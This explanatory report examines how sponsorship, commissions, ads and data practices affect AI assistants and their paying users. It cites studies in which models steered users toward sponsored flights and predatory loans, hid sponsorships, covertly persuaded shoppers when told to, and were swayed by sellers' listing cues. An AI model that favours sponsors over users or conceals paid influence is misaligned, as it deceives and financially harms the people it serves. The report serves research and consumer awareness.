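Telling a model to put the customer first does not guarantee that it will. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended it in more than 90% of trials. Claude 4.5 Opus, when it answered without extended reasoning, became much less likely to favour the sponsor whichever side the researchers told it to take.

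In another test, the user asked the assistant to book a flight with a specific airline that wasn't a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in more than 80% of trials. The researchers found no false statements about the flights. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out its price in 21% of cases on average and didn't disclose the sponsorship in 65%. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged the replies, so these rates depend partly on how it classified them.

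Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but when it mentioned the sponsored flight, it failed to disclose the sponsorship about 98% of the time. A model can therefore give comparatively fair advice without telling the user that a sponsor paid for part of it.

The models also promoted services that users didn't need or that could harm them. Gemini 3 Pro recommended a sponsored study service in 31% of trials in which it could solve the user's maths problem itself. GPT-5.1 recommended sponsored predatory loans in 71% of trials. *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* by Wadi and Ma (2026), which *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites, examines what its title calls "role-induced sponsorship bias" in both decision models and models that generate text.

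### Asking for a table

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, though individual models ranged from 17% to 81%. The two OpenAI models averaged 53.0%. The tendency therefore extends beyond the models that Wu and colleagues tested.

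The researchers then tested four requests that a user could add to her message. The most effective, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long, asked for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. It cut sponsored recommendations to 1.0% among the open-weight models and to zero for the two OpenAI models. The table probably works because it puts the two prices side by side, which makes the more expensive flight hard to justify.

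Asking an assistant for a comparison table is an easy and useful habit for shoppers on any plan. It works best against a biased system prompt, because in these tests the model always had the better flight's details. If a sponsor had paid to keep that flight out of the search results, it would have been missing from the table too. A table is also less useful when quality is hard to summarize. Prices are easy to compare, but a model with a bias from training could still list the features that favor one mattress over another.

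Comparing products doesn't help someone who shouldn't buy one at all. In the loan test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender to a user in financial trouble in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted a reply as promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan". This method would also count warnings against the lender, but a check of 30 replies suggested that such cases inflated the count by less than 2%. Maier and colleagues conclude that neither informed users nor price-comparison sites would solve this problem, which leaves it to the companies that train the models.

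The replication also shows how easily errors in such a test can make biased models look honest. In the first attempt, the sponsored flight seemed to win only 4.7% of the time, although the researchers expected about 65% from the original results. The model judging the replies was using up its word limit before it reached a verdict. In another error, the judge found the word "sponsoring" in the tested models' private reasoning and counted this as telling the user, so the rate of hidden sponsorship appeared to be 3% instead of roughly 96%.

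### Persuasion that shoppers didn't notice

A biased recommendation matters only if people follow it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two experiments with 2,012 people who often read e-books. Each participant browsed a real catalogue of Kindle titles and chose one to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

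Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. The others talked to a shopping assistant based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For some of these participants, the assistant only showed sponsored books first and used the books' original descriptions. For others, it had instructions to persuade them to choose a sponsored book.

The second experiment kept the persuasion but varied whether people were told about it. The researchers warned one group that the chatbot would promote some products, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label. For the other group, they told the model to hide its persuasion.

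| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score measures how well people identified the sponsored books. Each person's score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

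Changing the order of the books had little effect compared with persuasion. The chat that showed sponsored books first, without trying to persuade shoppers, did not do statistically significantly better than the search page. This is mildly reassuring about paid ranking, but these shoppers could swipe through several books, whereas an assistant that names or reserves a single hotel shows the user no alternatives.

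The labels had surprisingly little effect on what participants chose. With a warning beforehand and a label on every sponsored book, 55.5% still chose one, down from 61.2%, a drop small enough to be chance. Labels did help people identify the sponsored books, though the detection score was still only 35.1%. ChatGPT's labelled ads differ because they appear below a reply that is supposed to be independent. Sponsored Agents are a closer comparison because the whole conversation has a sponsor, and this result suggests that a label alone won't stop such an agent from being persuasive.

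Hiding the persuasion made it weaker but also harder to spot. The rate of sponsored choices fell by about 20 percentage points, though it was still almost twice the rate on the search page. This condition is the most relevant to an ad-free plan, because a company that secretly favoured sponsors there couldn't use labels without giving itself away and would have to accept the weaker effect.

The five models were about equally persuasive in these experiments, but they differed greatly in how much they favoured a sponsor in the flight tests. This is probably because Wu and colleagues gave the models a suggestion they could follow to varying degrees, while Salvi and colleagues explicitly told them to persuade. A model that resists a suggestion may therefore offer little protection against a company that gives it a direct order.

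Participants had little to lose, which may have made them easier to persuade. They weren't spending their own money, and because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, those books were no worse on average than the rest. Someone spending $800 on a mattress would probably look more carefully. The researchers did offer participants $1 in place of the book, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After learning which books were sponsored, a net of about 5% of participants in the persuasion groups switched from the book to the dollar, but most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

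This makes a company less likely to lose subscribers for favouring sponsors. In the earlier example of a magazine that charged $20 a year, favouring a sponsor stopped being profitable once 4% of subscribers noticed and cancelled. When the chatbot hid its persuasion, 14.6% of participants reported some bias, which would be more than enough if they all cancelled. But a survey had just asked those participants whether they had noticed any bias. Ordinary subscribers aren't asked, and they may be happy with the mattress they bought.

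## Commissions and partner deals in plans without ads

An AI company can charge a shop a commission when a subscriber who sees no ads buys a product the company's assistant recommends. At a hypothetical fee of 2%, a $500 mattress would earn the company $10, half the monthly price of ChatGPT Plus. ChatGPT's ads bring in about $2.50 a year per weekly user, so the commission would equal about four years of ad revenue from one weekly user.

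A shop that pays an AI company a commission is a sponsor, just as an advertiser is. AI companies can also earn money through affiliate links, promoted apps and licensing deals, which need not look like ads. These payments put the user's interests at risk when the company earns more from one recommendation than from another.

### Instant Checkout

OpenAI introduced a sales fee for merchants more than four months before its first ad. On 29 September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans on the Free, Plus and Pro plans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. Subscribers could pay with the card they already used for their subscription. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), merchants paid "a small fee" on each completed purchase, and users paid nothing extra.

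It emerged in January 2026 that merchants who use Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, would pay 4% of their ChatGPT sales on top of Shopify's usual charges, according to InternetRetailing's *Shopify merchants face 4% OpenAI fee on ChatGPT sales, reports The Information* (2026). Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce* reports that OpenAI has since confirmed the rate. At 4%, OpenAI earns $20 from a $500 purchase, the same as the price of a month of Plus. Google and Microsoft charged merchants nothing for sales through Gemini and Copilot at the time, according to Retail Brew's *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee* (2026).

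OpenAI promised that the fee would not influence ChatGPT's product results and that items with Instant Checkout were "not preferred". But the same announcement listed "whether Instant Checkout is enabled" among the factors ChatGPT considers when several merchants sell the same product. Both statements can be true if the promise covers which product ChatGPT recommends and the list covers which merchant it sends the buyer to. eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT* concluded that ChatGPT might place a merchant with Instant Checkout above a rival selling the same product.

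Enabling checkout could help a merchant rank higher, though OpenAI didn't publish how much. OpenAI said it considered checkout to improve the user's experience, and buying with a tap is convenient. This was sponsor influence only if OpenAI would have ranked those merchants lower without the fee. Outsiders can't tell, because the merchants who offered checkout also paid the fee. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by ignoring checkout in its rankings and showing a "Buy" button wherever checkout was available.

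OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026). Several people involved said the feature didn't drive sales, according to Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026). Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that Walmart's conversion rate (the share of shoppers who go on to buy) was three times lower for purchases inside ChatGPT than when ChatGPT sent people to Walmart's website. OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners after the change, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*.

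OpenAI announced on 24 March, in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), that it now concentrates on helping people find products, which they then buy through the merchant's own checkout. Shops send OpenAI lists of their goods and promotions, and ChatGPT uses these when users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans ask what to buy. Target, Sephora and Best Buy were among the first large retailers to take part, and Shopify supplies its merchants' lists automatically. OpenAI disclosed no fee for inclusion or for sales on a merchant's own site.

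### When a uniform fee is fair to every shop

An AI company that charges commission can argue that a uniform fee gives it no reason to favour one shop over another. If every shop pays 4% and two of them sell the same mattress for $500, the company earns $20 whichever one gets the sale. This is a good argument when the user has already decided what to buy and every shop pays the commission.

Not every shop paid OpenAI a commission through Instant Checkout. InternetRetailing reported that Shopify merchants could switch off selling in ChatGPT and still appear in its answers, with links to their own websites. So OpenAI could earn $20 if a user bought from a shop that sold through ChatGPT and nothing if she bought from one that didn't.

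A percentage fee also rewards the company for recommending more expensive products. At 4%, it earns $32 on an $800 mattress, $20 on a $500 mattress, and $1.20 on a $30 board to put under the old mattress. A flat fee of $5 an order would remove the incentive to recommend the more expensive mattress, but the company would still earn nothing by telling the user to keep the one she has. Financial advisers who earn commissions have the same incentive to sell, and some countries have banned those commissions.

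The fee may not stay uniform either. A large retailer can bargain for a lower rate, and a shop that badly wants customers may offer a higher one. On a $500 purchase, one percentage point is worth $5, a quarter of the monthly price of Plus.

### Affiliate links

Commissions like those *Consumer Reports* earns usually come from affiliate links, which carry a code that identifies who sent the buyer. These commissions work much like a checkout fee, except that the buyer pays on the shop's own website. Forrester's *Zero-Click Search Comes For Checkout* compared OpenAI's launch of Instant Checkout to Rakuten, which runs an affiliate network, and predicted that the income would let OpenAI delay selling ads. OpenAI began running ads less than five months later.

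Each shop sets its own affiliate commission rate, and many have no affiliate programme, so a company that earned commissions through its assistant would have a reason to make it favour the shops that paid most. When OpenAI handed checkout back to merchants in March, it didn't mention affiliate commissions. If it started collecting them, the only sign a subscriber saw might be a slightly longer web address.

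### The December 2025 dispute over promoted apps

In October 2025 OpenAI began letting other companies offer apps inside ChatGPT. By early December, paying subscribers were complaining about messages that promoted the exercise bike company Peloton and the retailer Target, according to Ha's *OpenAI says it’s turned off app suggestions that look like ads* (2025). OpenAI said that it was only testing ways to suggest apps built for ChatGPT and that the suggestions had no financial component.

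OpenAI's executives didn't agree on how serious this was. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that no ad tests were running and that the screenshots were "either not real or not ads", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI addresses user complaints over "promotional messages" in ChatGPT*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, agreed on 5 December that "anything that feels like an ad needs to be handled with care" and said that OpenAI had fallen short. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI turned the suggestions off while it worked on making them more relevant, and was considering a setting to reduce or stop them.

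If Peloton and Target paid nothing, Turley was right that the suggestions weren't ads, and they weren't sponsor influence either. But subscribers had no way to check, because a paid suggestion would have looked the same. A company could also start with free suggestions and charge for them later without changing anything on the screen.

Apps have since become a more important way to shop in ChatGPT. In March 2026 Walmart introduced one that takes users from ChatGPT's suggestions into a Walmart shop, where they can link their accounts and use Walmart's payment system. OpenAI didn't disclose whether Walmart pays for this.

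### Licensing deals that include prominence

In a licensing deal, the AI company usually pays a newspaper or magazine to use its articles, so the publisher doesn't look like a sponsor. But the publisher can accept a lower fee in return for better placement. If it would normally charge $10 million a year but accepts $8 million and a promise of prominent links, it has in effect paid $2 million a year for the links.

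According to a leaked presentation described by *Adweek* in May 2024, OpenAI offered selected publishers priority placement in chats, more prominent links and payments that depended partly on how many users engaged with their material. OpenAI said the article contained mischaracterisations and outdated information. The presentation doesn't show what terms any publisher finally signed, and the contracts are confidential.

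A user who asks for news may gain from a licensing deal between the AI company and a newspaper if it brings her better reporting. She is worse off if the deal leads the assistant to rank the newspaper's mattress reviews above more careful ones. The newspaper may also earn affiliate commissions on the mattresses it reviews, in which case a shop's money has influenced her choice even though none of it went to the AI company.

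### Agents that do the shopping

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that keep working after the user closes the app. OpenAI first offered them to individuals only on the Pro plan, then opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests using them to look for a cheaper internet contract or watch for apartments. Websites that compare internet contracts often depend on commissions from the providers, so these are tasks in which third parties already pay for customers.

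Dots can also buy things. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment system on 13 November, initially for American Pro subscribers. By early December, Americans on Plus could also have a dot check out for them, as Keverenge reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026). Users add a card once, then approve each purchase after seeing the items and the total.

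OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases "for now", according to CNBC reporting cited in Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026). So Wallet purchases currently carry no commission that could influence a dot's choices. But OpenAI charged merchants on the same kind of sale a year ago, and it could do so again through the payment system it now has.

A fee would matter more when an agent picks the product than when the user gets a list, because the user may see only the mattress the dot chose. OpenAI expects that people will eventually let agents make purchases for them, within limits on spending, categories or time. If someone let a dot spend $500 a month on household goods, a 2% fee would earn OpenAI $10 a month.

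Constantin reports that United Airlines will block agents from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its site. A dot might choose another airline just because it can't complete a booking with United. Forrester reports that Amazon also agreed in February to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. This gives OpenAI a reason to please a very large retailer, even though an investment isn't a commission. There is no evidence that ChatGPT favours Amazon, and Amazon's block on agents makes it harder for dots to shop there.

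Meta, the owner of Facebook, plans to charge businesses a fee when its rival agent, Muse, helps complete a sale. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors about the plan on 21 October, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Meta also wants to earn money from Muse subscriptions, according to *Meta's Muse AI* (Sunny). If it does both, it could collect from the user and the business at once.

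Muse's reported instructions already favour some sellers. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants*, describes a file published by State of Brand. Under its instructions, Muse must fill its top five picks with well-known merchants and search at most three web stores per request. Users can buy a product in the chat only if it is in Meta's own catalogue.

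Nothing suggests that merchants paid for these rules. Meta may think well-known shops are more reliable and a short search is faster. But a small shop with a better price can lose the sale because Muse never checks it. If Meta charges only for sales completed in the chat, it will also have a financial reason to steer buyers towards its catalogue.

| Way of buying | Plans | What the seller pays the AI company | Latest position |
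|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Instant Checkout | Free, Plus and Pro at launch | 4% for Shopify merchants | Withdrawn from general use in March 2026 |
| A shop's own site, found through ChatGPT | Free, Go, Plus and Pro | No fee disclosed | In use |
| Walmart's app in ChatGPT | Not specified at launch | No fee disclosed | In use since March 2026 |
| A dot with ChatGPT Wallet | Plus and Pro in the United States | Nothing for now | In use since November 2026 |
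| Meta's Muse | Free, with plans to earn from subscriptions | A fee on completed sales | Fee planned as of October 2026 |

### Ads from outside tools

Even if an AI company takes no money from sellers, ads can reach its agents through tools that others run. An agent looking for a hotel, for example, may search with an outside booking tool. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. A tool's operator can include paid items in the results, and the user sees only what the model passes on.

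*Ads for Agents*, published in November 2026, was an attempt to measure how common this is. The researchers contacted 101,363 publicly accessible MCP servers and found evidence of advertising on 579 of them, or 0.57%. On 226 servers, they found ads in the results. They also read the code of 122,656 packages that people can install on their own computers, and only 52 served ads.

The ads were rare but poorly labelled. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and 42.2% had neither that label nor any of the four other disclosures the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the ad. About 65% of the links hid their destinations. An ordinary ad blocker wouldn't have helped much, since a widely used blocklist matched only 4.5% of the links.

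Many tools adjusted their ads to the request. The researchers got almost the same ads when they repeated a query, but the ads often changed when they switched topics or kept the topic and made clear that the user wanted to buy something. The quality of each tool's disclosures stayed the same.

At least 173 advertising networks now offer to place ads in front of agents, but most of the ads the researchers could trace came from the tools' own operators, often as affiliate links. A rule that covered only the networks would therefore miss most of these ads. The researchers propose that tools add a standard marker to each paid item in their results, which the agent's software could show to the user regardless of what the model wrote.

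These figures are a lower limit, because the researchers couldn't test another 159,724 servers that required a login. They also traced the ads only as far as the results a model would receive, and didn't measure how many people used the tools or whether anyone paid for a particular ad. Still, a subscriber on an ad-free plan who connects one of these tools to her agent may get advice based on ads. This isn't sponsor influence, because the money would go to the tool's operator, not the AI company, but it could harm her just as much.

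### What sellers can do without paying

Sellers can also influence an assistant without paying the AI company, by changing how they describe their products. A model may rank headphones higher if their listing includes the words "Recommended by audio experts". *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured how much such a phrase is worth.

The researchers showed models two headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, ratings and specifications, and added a sentence to one description. They then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. The sentence's *price-equivalent* is the smallest g at which S(g) is one half or less, where S(g) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the added sentence when it costs g per cent more than the other. The researchers also swapped the products' positions and moved the sentence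 between them, so neither a product's place in the list nor its name could explain the result.

The main results come from 113,472 trials on seven models. In six of the conditions, the models chose the product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price-equivalents of the six sentences differed widely, from 1.6% to 21.4%. For $100 headphones, the weakest sentence was worth $1.60 and the strongest $21.40.

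Some of these sentences may give the model useful information. A product that truly has 100,000 customers may well be better than one with few, but the models had no evidence for the number beyond the seller's claim. Other wording changed the choice without adding information. Models would pay one of the largest premiums for a product when its listing read "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and its rival's read "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", though both describe the same return rate.

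The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and had to choose between two products without searching for more evidence. A current agent that reads independent reviews might do better. The researchers also tested Jev, a model that gives a probability for each choice instead of writing text. It resisted most of the sentences but responded to the strongest claims about popularity.

Refusing sponsors' money wouldn't protect subscribers from this kind of influence. Even if Anthropic kept its promise that advertisers won't influence Claude's responses, Claude might still recommend the headphones with the better-written listing. The remedy is a model that checks sellers' claims or gives them less weight. A company that earns nothing from sales has no financial reason to delay building one, while a company that earns a percentage might be slower to fix a weakness that leads users to buy more expensive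 headphones.

Buecheler and colleagues also found that models tend to choose whichever product they read first. Sellers can't set that order, but the company that runs the assistant can, and charging a seller for first place would be sponsor influence.

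## What companies do with paying users' conversations

Suppose a ChatGPT Plus subscriber spends a month planning a new kitchen with the assistant. By the end, her chats contain her budget, her taste in tiles and the date her builder starts. OpenAI shows her no ads, but a company that runs an assistant can use such conversations commercially in four ways:

- to train its models
- to choose the ads she sees inside the assistant
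- to choose the ads she sees on its other services
- to pass or sell information about her to other firms

A company can call a plan ad-free as long as it shows subscribers no ads inside the assistant. If it also owns a search engine or a social network, it can still use what a subscriber tells the assistant, such as her plans for her kitchen, to choose the ads she sees on those services. Separate terms govern whether the company can train models on conversations or disclose them to others. These terms usually protect business accounts better than personal ones but make little distinction between free and paid personal plans.

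### Training on subscribers' chats

By default, OpenAI trains its models on chats from personal accounts, whether Free, Plus or Pro, but users can switch this off, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Training is off by default for business products such as ChatGPT Business, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), updated on 13 March.

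Switching the setting off protects only new conversations. If a user deletes an old chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, unless the company has already removed identifying details from the chat and separated it from the user's account. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated 24 August, lists feedback as a separate reason to use a chat for training, so if a user rates an answer, OpenAI may train on that chat even with the setting off. Some OpenAI staff and contractors can also read chats to improve its models unless the user has switched the setting off. They may still read chats after that to investigate abuse, give support or handle legal matters.

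Under an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic trained on a chat only if its safety systems had flagged it, or if the user had reported it or opted in. In August 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it would ask everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether to allow training on their chats. After 8 October, existing users couldn't continue using Claude until they chose. The training switch in the pop-up was already on, so anyone who clicked "Accept" without reading agreed to training.

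Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows their use in training, and for 30 days otherwise. It doesn't use deleted chats for future training. The policy change didn't apply to developers or to business, education and government customers.

Anthropic wanted to train on its subscribers' chats even though it had no advertisers. It said the chats would help it build better models and detect scams and abuse, and many subscribers may consider that a fair trade. This training isn't sponsor influence, because no third party pays for it. But Anthropic gave the people who paid most for an ad-free assistant the same choice about their chats as those who paid nothing.

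Google's Keep Activity setting for the Gemini app is on by default for adults. Since September 2025 Google has used a sample of the files people upload, as well as their chats, to improve its services. Human reviewers read some of the chats, and Google can keep those for up to three years, even if the user deletes her history. A personal AI Pro subscription doesn't change this, though Google promises organisations that use its Workspace software that it won't train general models on their data without permission.

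Microsoft announced in August 2024 that it would train on people's conversations with the consumer version of Copilot, its assistant, unless they opted out or were using work accounts. It also says it doesn't train its main models on what home subscribers ask the Copilot built into Word and Excel. This is one of the few cases where a personal subscription changes how a company treats conversations.

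| Company | Training on personal accounts | Training on business accounts | Use of personal chats to choose ads | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default, including Plus and Pro | Off by default | Inside ChatGPT, on Free and Go | March to September 2026 |
| Anthropic | User must choose, including on Pro and Max | Outside the 2025 change | Claude has no ads | October 2025, July 2026 |
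| Google | On by default in Gemini, including paid plans | Only with permission | Not from the Gemini app; possible from AI Mode | 2025 |
| Microsoft | On by default in Copilot, but off in home Office apps | Off | Allowed, subject to ad settings | 2024–2025 |
| Meta | On, with no general opt-out in the United States | Off for developers using its Llama service | On Facebook and Instagram | April and December 2025 |

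### Ads on a company's other services

Meta is the clearest case of a company that uses chats in one product to choose ads in another. On 1 October 2025 it announced that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram, starting on 16 December. Its example was a user who chats about hiking and later sees ads for hiking boots. Users can adjust their ad preferences, but they can opt out of this use only by not talking to the assistant. Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about sensitive subjects such as religion, health, politics and sexual orientation. The policy initially excluded the European Union, Britain and South Korea.

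A company can earn advertising money from conversations with an assistant that shows no ads. If Meta sold an ad-free subscription to Muse, its shopping agent, and kept its current rule for using conversations, subscribers would pay to remove ads from Muse, but their conversations would still help Meta choose which ads to show them on Instagram.

In 2025, Google told Gemini app users that it wasn't using their chats to show them ads and would let them know if this changed. But questions typed into AI Mode are searches, and Google can store them in users' Web & App Activity, which it uses to personalise ads across its services if their settings allow.

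Microsoft promises not to target ads using what people say in email or "human-to-human chat". That wording leaves out conversations with Copilot.

### What leaves the company

OpenAI advertises itself on other companies' sites. To do this, it sends social networks and advertising platforms a user's IP address, a browser or device code, or a scrambled version of their email address or phone number. It may also send whether the user signed up for the free plan or looked at a page about a particular product. It doesn't send chats or uploaded files. OpenAI shares paying subscribers' data in this way too, unless they turn this off under "Marketing Privacy" in the settings.

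Some American state laws call this "sharing" for targeted advertising and treat it separately from selling data. OpenAI can therefore promise never to sell data and still give some of it to advertising platforms. Anthropic also promises not to sell data. A clause quoted by ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies, lets users opt out of sharing for ads that promote Anthropic's own products. OpenAI's European policy doesn't mention marketing partners.

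Personal data can also leave an AI company through shopping. In April 2026 OpenAI added "search and shopping providers" to the companies that may receive personal data, PPC Land reported. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, its policy of 8 July has new details about what Claude passes to outside services that a user connects. If the kitchen planner lets an agent order her tiles, the shop needs her name and address, handles them under its own privacy policy, and may then add her to its customer list.

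### How a shop matches its customers to ChatGPT accounts

Advertisers on ChatGPT can use such lists to reach people they already know. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* gives the procedure, which for the tile shop would work like this:

1. The shop exports its customers' email addresses, phone numbers or Google advertising IDs, which are codes that identify a phone to advertisers. Under OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published on 10 November, the list must come from the shop's own dealings with people and not from a data broker.
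2. The shop or OpenAI puts the entries in a standard form. "Anna@Example.com" becomes "anna@example.com", and phone numbers get a country code.
3. The shop can *hash* the email addresses and phone numbers before uploading them. The method, SHA-256, turns each one into a string of 64 characters, and the same address always produces the same string.
4. OpenAI looks for matches in its own records. To match hashed addresses, a company can hash the addresses it already holds and compare the results.
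5. After about 20 to 30 minutes, the shop learns how many people matched, but not which ones. OpenAI usually deletes the uploaded file within 24 hours.
6. The shop can then show ads only to the matched people, keep ads away from them, or bid more or less to reach them.

Hashing protects the list if a stranger gets hold of it, because the strings are hard to turn back into addresses. It doesn't hide Anna from a company that already has her email address, and OpenAI needs to recognise her for the match to work.

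The shop needs at least 25,000 matched users to target a list or change its bids, but it can use a shorter list to exclude people. It can multiply its bid by 0.1 to 10. If it normally pays up to $2 for a click, a multiplier of 5 lets it bid $10 for a click from a past customer. Advertisers can therefore pay more to reach people with money without OpenAI certifying the audience, because the shop already knows who spent $8,000 on tiles.

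When PPC Land described the feature in May 2026, OpenAI didn't appear to offer *lookalike audiences*, in which a platform finds people who resemble those on a list. Facebook added these after it introduced customer lists. If OpenAI did the same, it would have to decide whether to use subscribers' accounts to find similar people, even though the subscribers would never see the resulting ads.

### Whether subscribers' data can reach OpenAI's ad business

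OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 10 September, limits ad personalisation to Free and Go users and lists measuring ads as a purpose for using data from those users only. Plus subscribers build up no history of ads seen or clicked while on that plan.

OpenAI's *Ad Tools Data Processing Addendum* (2026), effective 19 August, describes matching an advertiser's customer list against "OpenAI users, identifiers, or other eligible records", but doesn't say whether Plus and Pro accounts are eligible. This could affect whether an advertiser can use its list. Suppose the tile shop's list matches 27,000 accounts, of which 3,000 belong to subscribers. The shop can target the other 24,000 only if OpenAI counts the subscribers towards the 25,000 minimum.

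The addendum gives the people on the list one protection. When OpenAI matches records, it acts as the shop's *processor*, a legal term for a company that handles data on another's instructions. The *Ad Tools Terms* describe a much wider purpose, developing and improving OpenAI's products, but the addendum takes precedence if the two conflict.

OpenAI has more freedom with the data that advertisers send through its pixel and similar tools. Under OpenAI's *Conversion Terms* (2026), published on 12 June, this data can include email addresses, phone numbers, website visits and purchases. OpenAI may use it to report on ads, build custom audiences and improve its services, and within those terms it decides how to do this for most of the data. A shop normally doesn't know which ChatGPT plan a visitor to its website has, so if the tile shop uses the pixel, a Plus subscriber's order could reach OpenAI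 along with everyone else's.

OpenAI has also broadened its description of how it uses this information. In the May version of its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI said it used advertisers' data for purposes "including" measuring and improving ads shown to Free and Go users. In September it changed this to measuring and improving "our Services", including those ads. The earlier wording didn't strictly limit OpenAI to ads, but the new wording makes it easier for the company to use data about a subscriber's purchases for other purposes.

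OpenAI doesn't explain whether it would credit an ad with a purchase if someone saw the ad on Go, upgraded to Plus and then bought the product. Downgrading is more troubling, because if the kitchen planner cancels Plus and returns to Free, OpenAI may use her past chats and memories to personalise ads, depending on her settings. Its help page lists no exception for chats from the months when she was paying. She might want to delete those chats or turn off the "Past chats and memory" control before she downgrades.

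Training could also connect subscribers' chats to advertising. OpenAI uses language models to select ads, and by default it can use subscribers' chats to improve its services. There is no sign that it trains its ad models on those chats, but its promise not to share chat content for advertising wouldn't rule this out, because the promise covers only what OpenAI gives to others.

OpenAI's policies leave it unclear whether subscribers' data is used for ad measurement or audience building. Some information about their purchases very probably reaches the company, since a tracking pixel on an advertiser's site can't easily filter out Plus users. Only OpenAI knows whether it links this information to their accounts or discards it. It could resolve most of the doubt by stating that it excludes Plus and Pro accounts from ad measurement and from matching against advertisers' customer lists.

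The limits on advertisers are firmer. OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* (2026), updated on 15 October, bar them from using the reports they receive to identify people or build profiles of OpenAI's users. For example, an advertiser can't lawfully use those reports to compile a list of ChatGPT subscribers and sell it to a luxury hotel. The terms don't restrict what OpenAI does with its own records.

### Meta's "pay or consent" offer in Europe

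In November 2023 Meta told Facebook and Instagram users in Europe that they could either agree to personalised ads and continue for free, or pay €9.99 a month on the web (€12.99 on a phone) to see no ads. This arrangement, which critics called "pay or consent", is the closest legal test so far of what users get when they pay for privacy.

Meta said it would not show subscribers ads on Facebook or Instagram, or use their information for ads, while they subscribed. The promise did not cover every use of their data. When Meta began training AI on European adults' public posts in May 2025, subscribing did not opt people out, and those who wanted to refuse had to file an objection.

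Meta's original subscription price of €9.99 a month was fairly high compared with what it earned from ads. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook took in about $23 per European user, or less than $8 a month. Even after sales tax, the subscription brought in more, but it also covered Instagram, and the people most likely to pay may have been worth more to advertisers.

Meta had some legal support for charging. In July 2023 the EU's highest court said that people who refuse consent to such data use must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". But from March 2024 Meta also had to comply fully with the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms. The law requires platforms to get consent before combining people's data across their services, and to offer those who refuse a less personalised but equivalent version.

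On 23 April 2025 the European Commission found that Meta had broken this rule and fined it €200 million, about half a day of its revenue. The Commission said an ad-free service for €9.99 wasn't equivalent to a free one, so people who wanted Meta to use less of their data had no real choice. It objected to how Meta treated people who didn't pay, and didn't accuse the company of misusing subscribers' data. Meta replied that the court had accepted subscriptions and that the Commission was forcing it to offer a worse product, and it challenged the decision in court.

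The fine covered only the period up to November 2024, when Meta cut the web price to €5.99 and added a free version with "less personalised" ads. These were based mainly on what a person was looking at in that session, plus details such as age and location, and some couldn't be skipped for a few seconds. The Commission wasn't satisfied, and in December 2025 it announced that Meta would give users a clearer choice, from January 2026, between fully personalised ads and ads that used less of their data. The Commission said it would look at how many people chose each option before deciding whether Meta complied.

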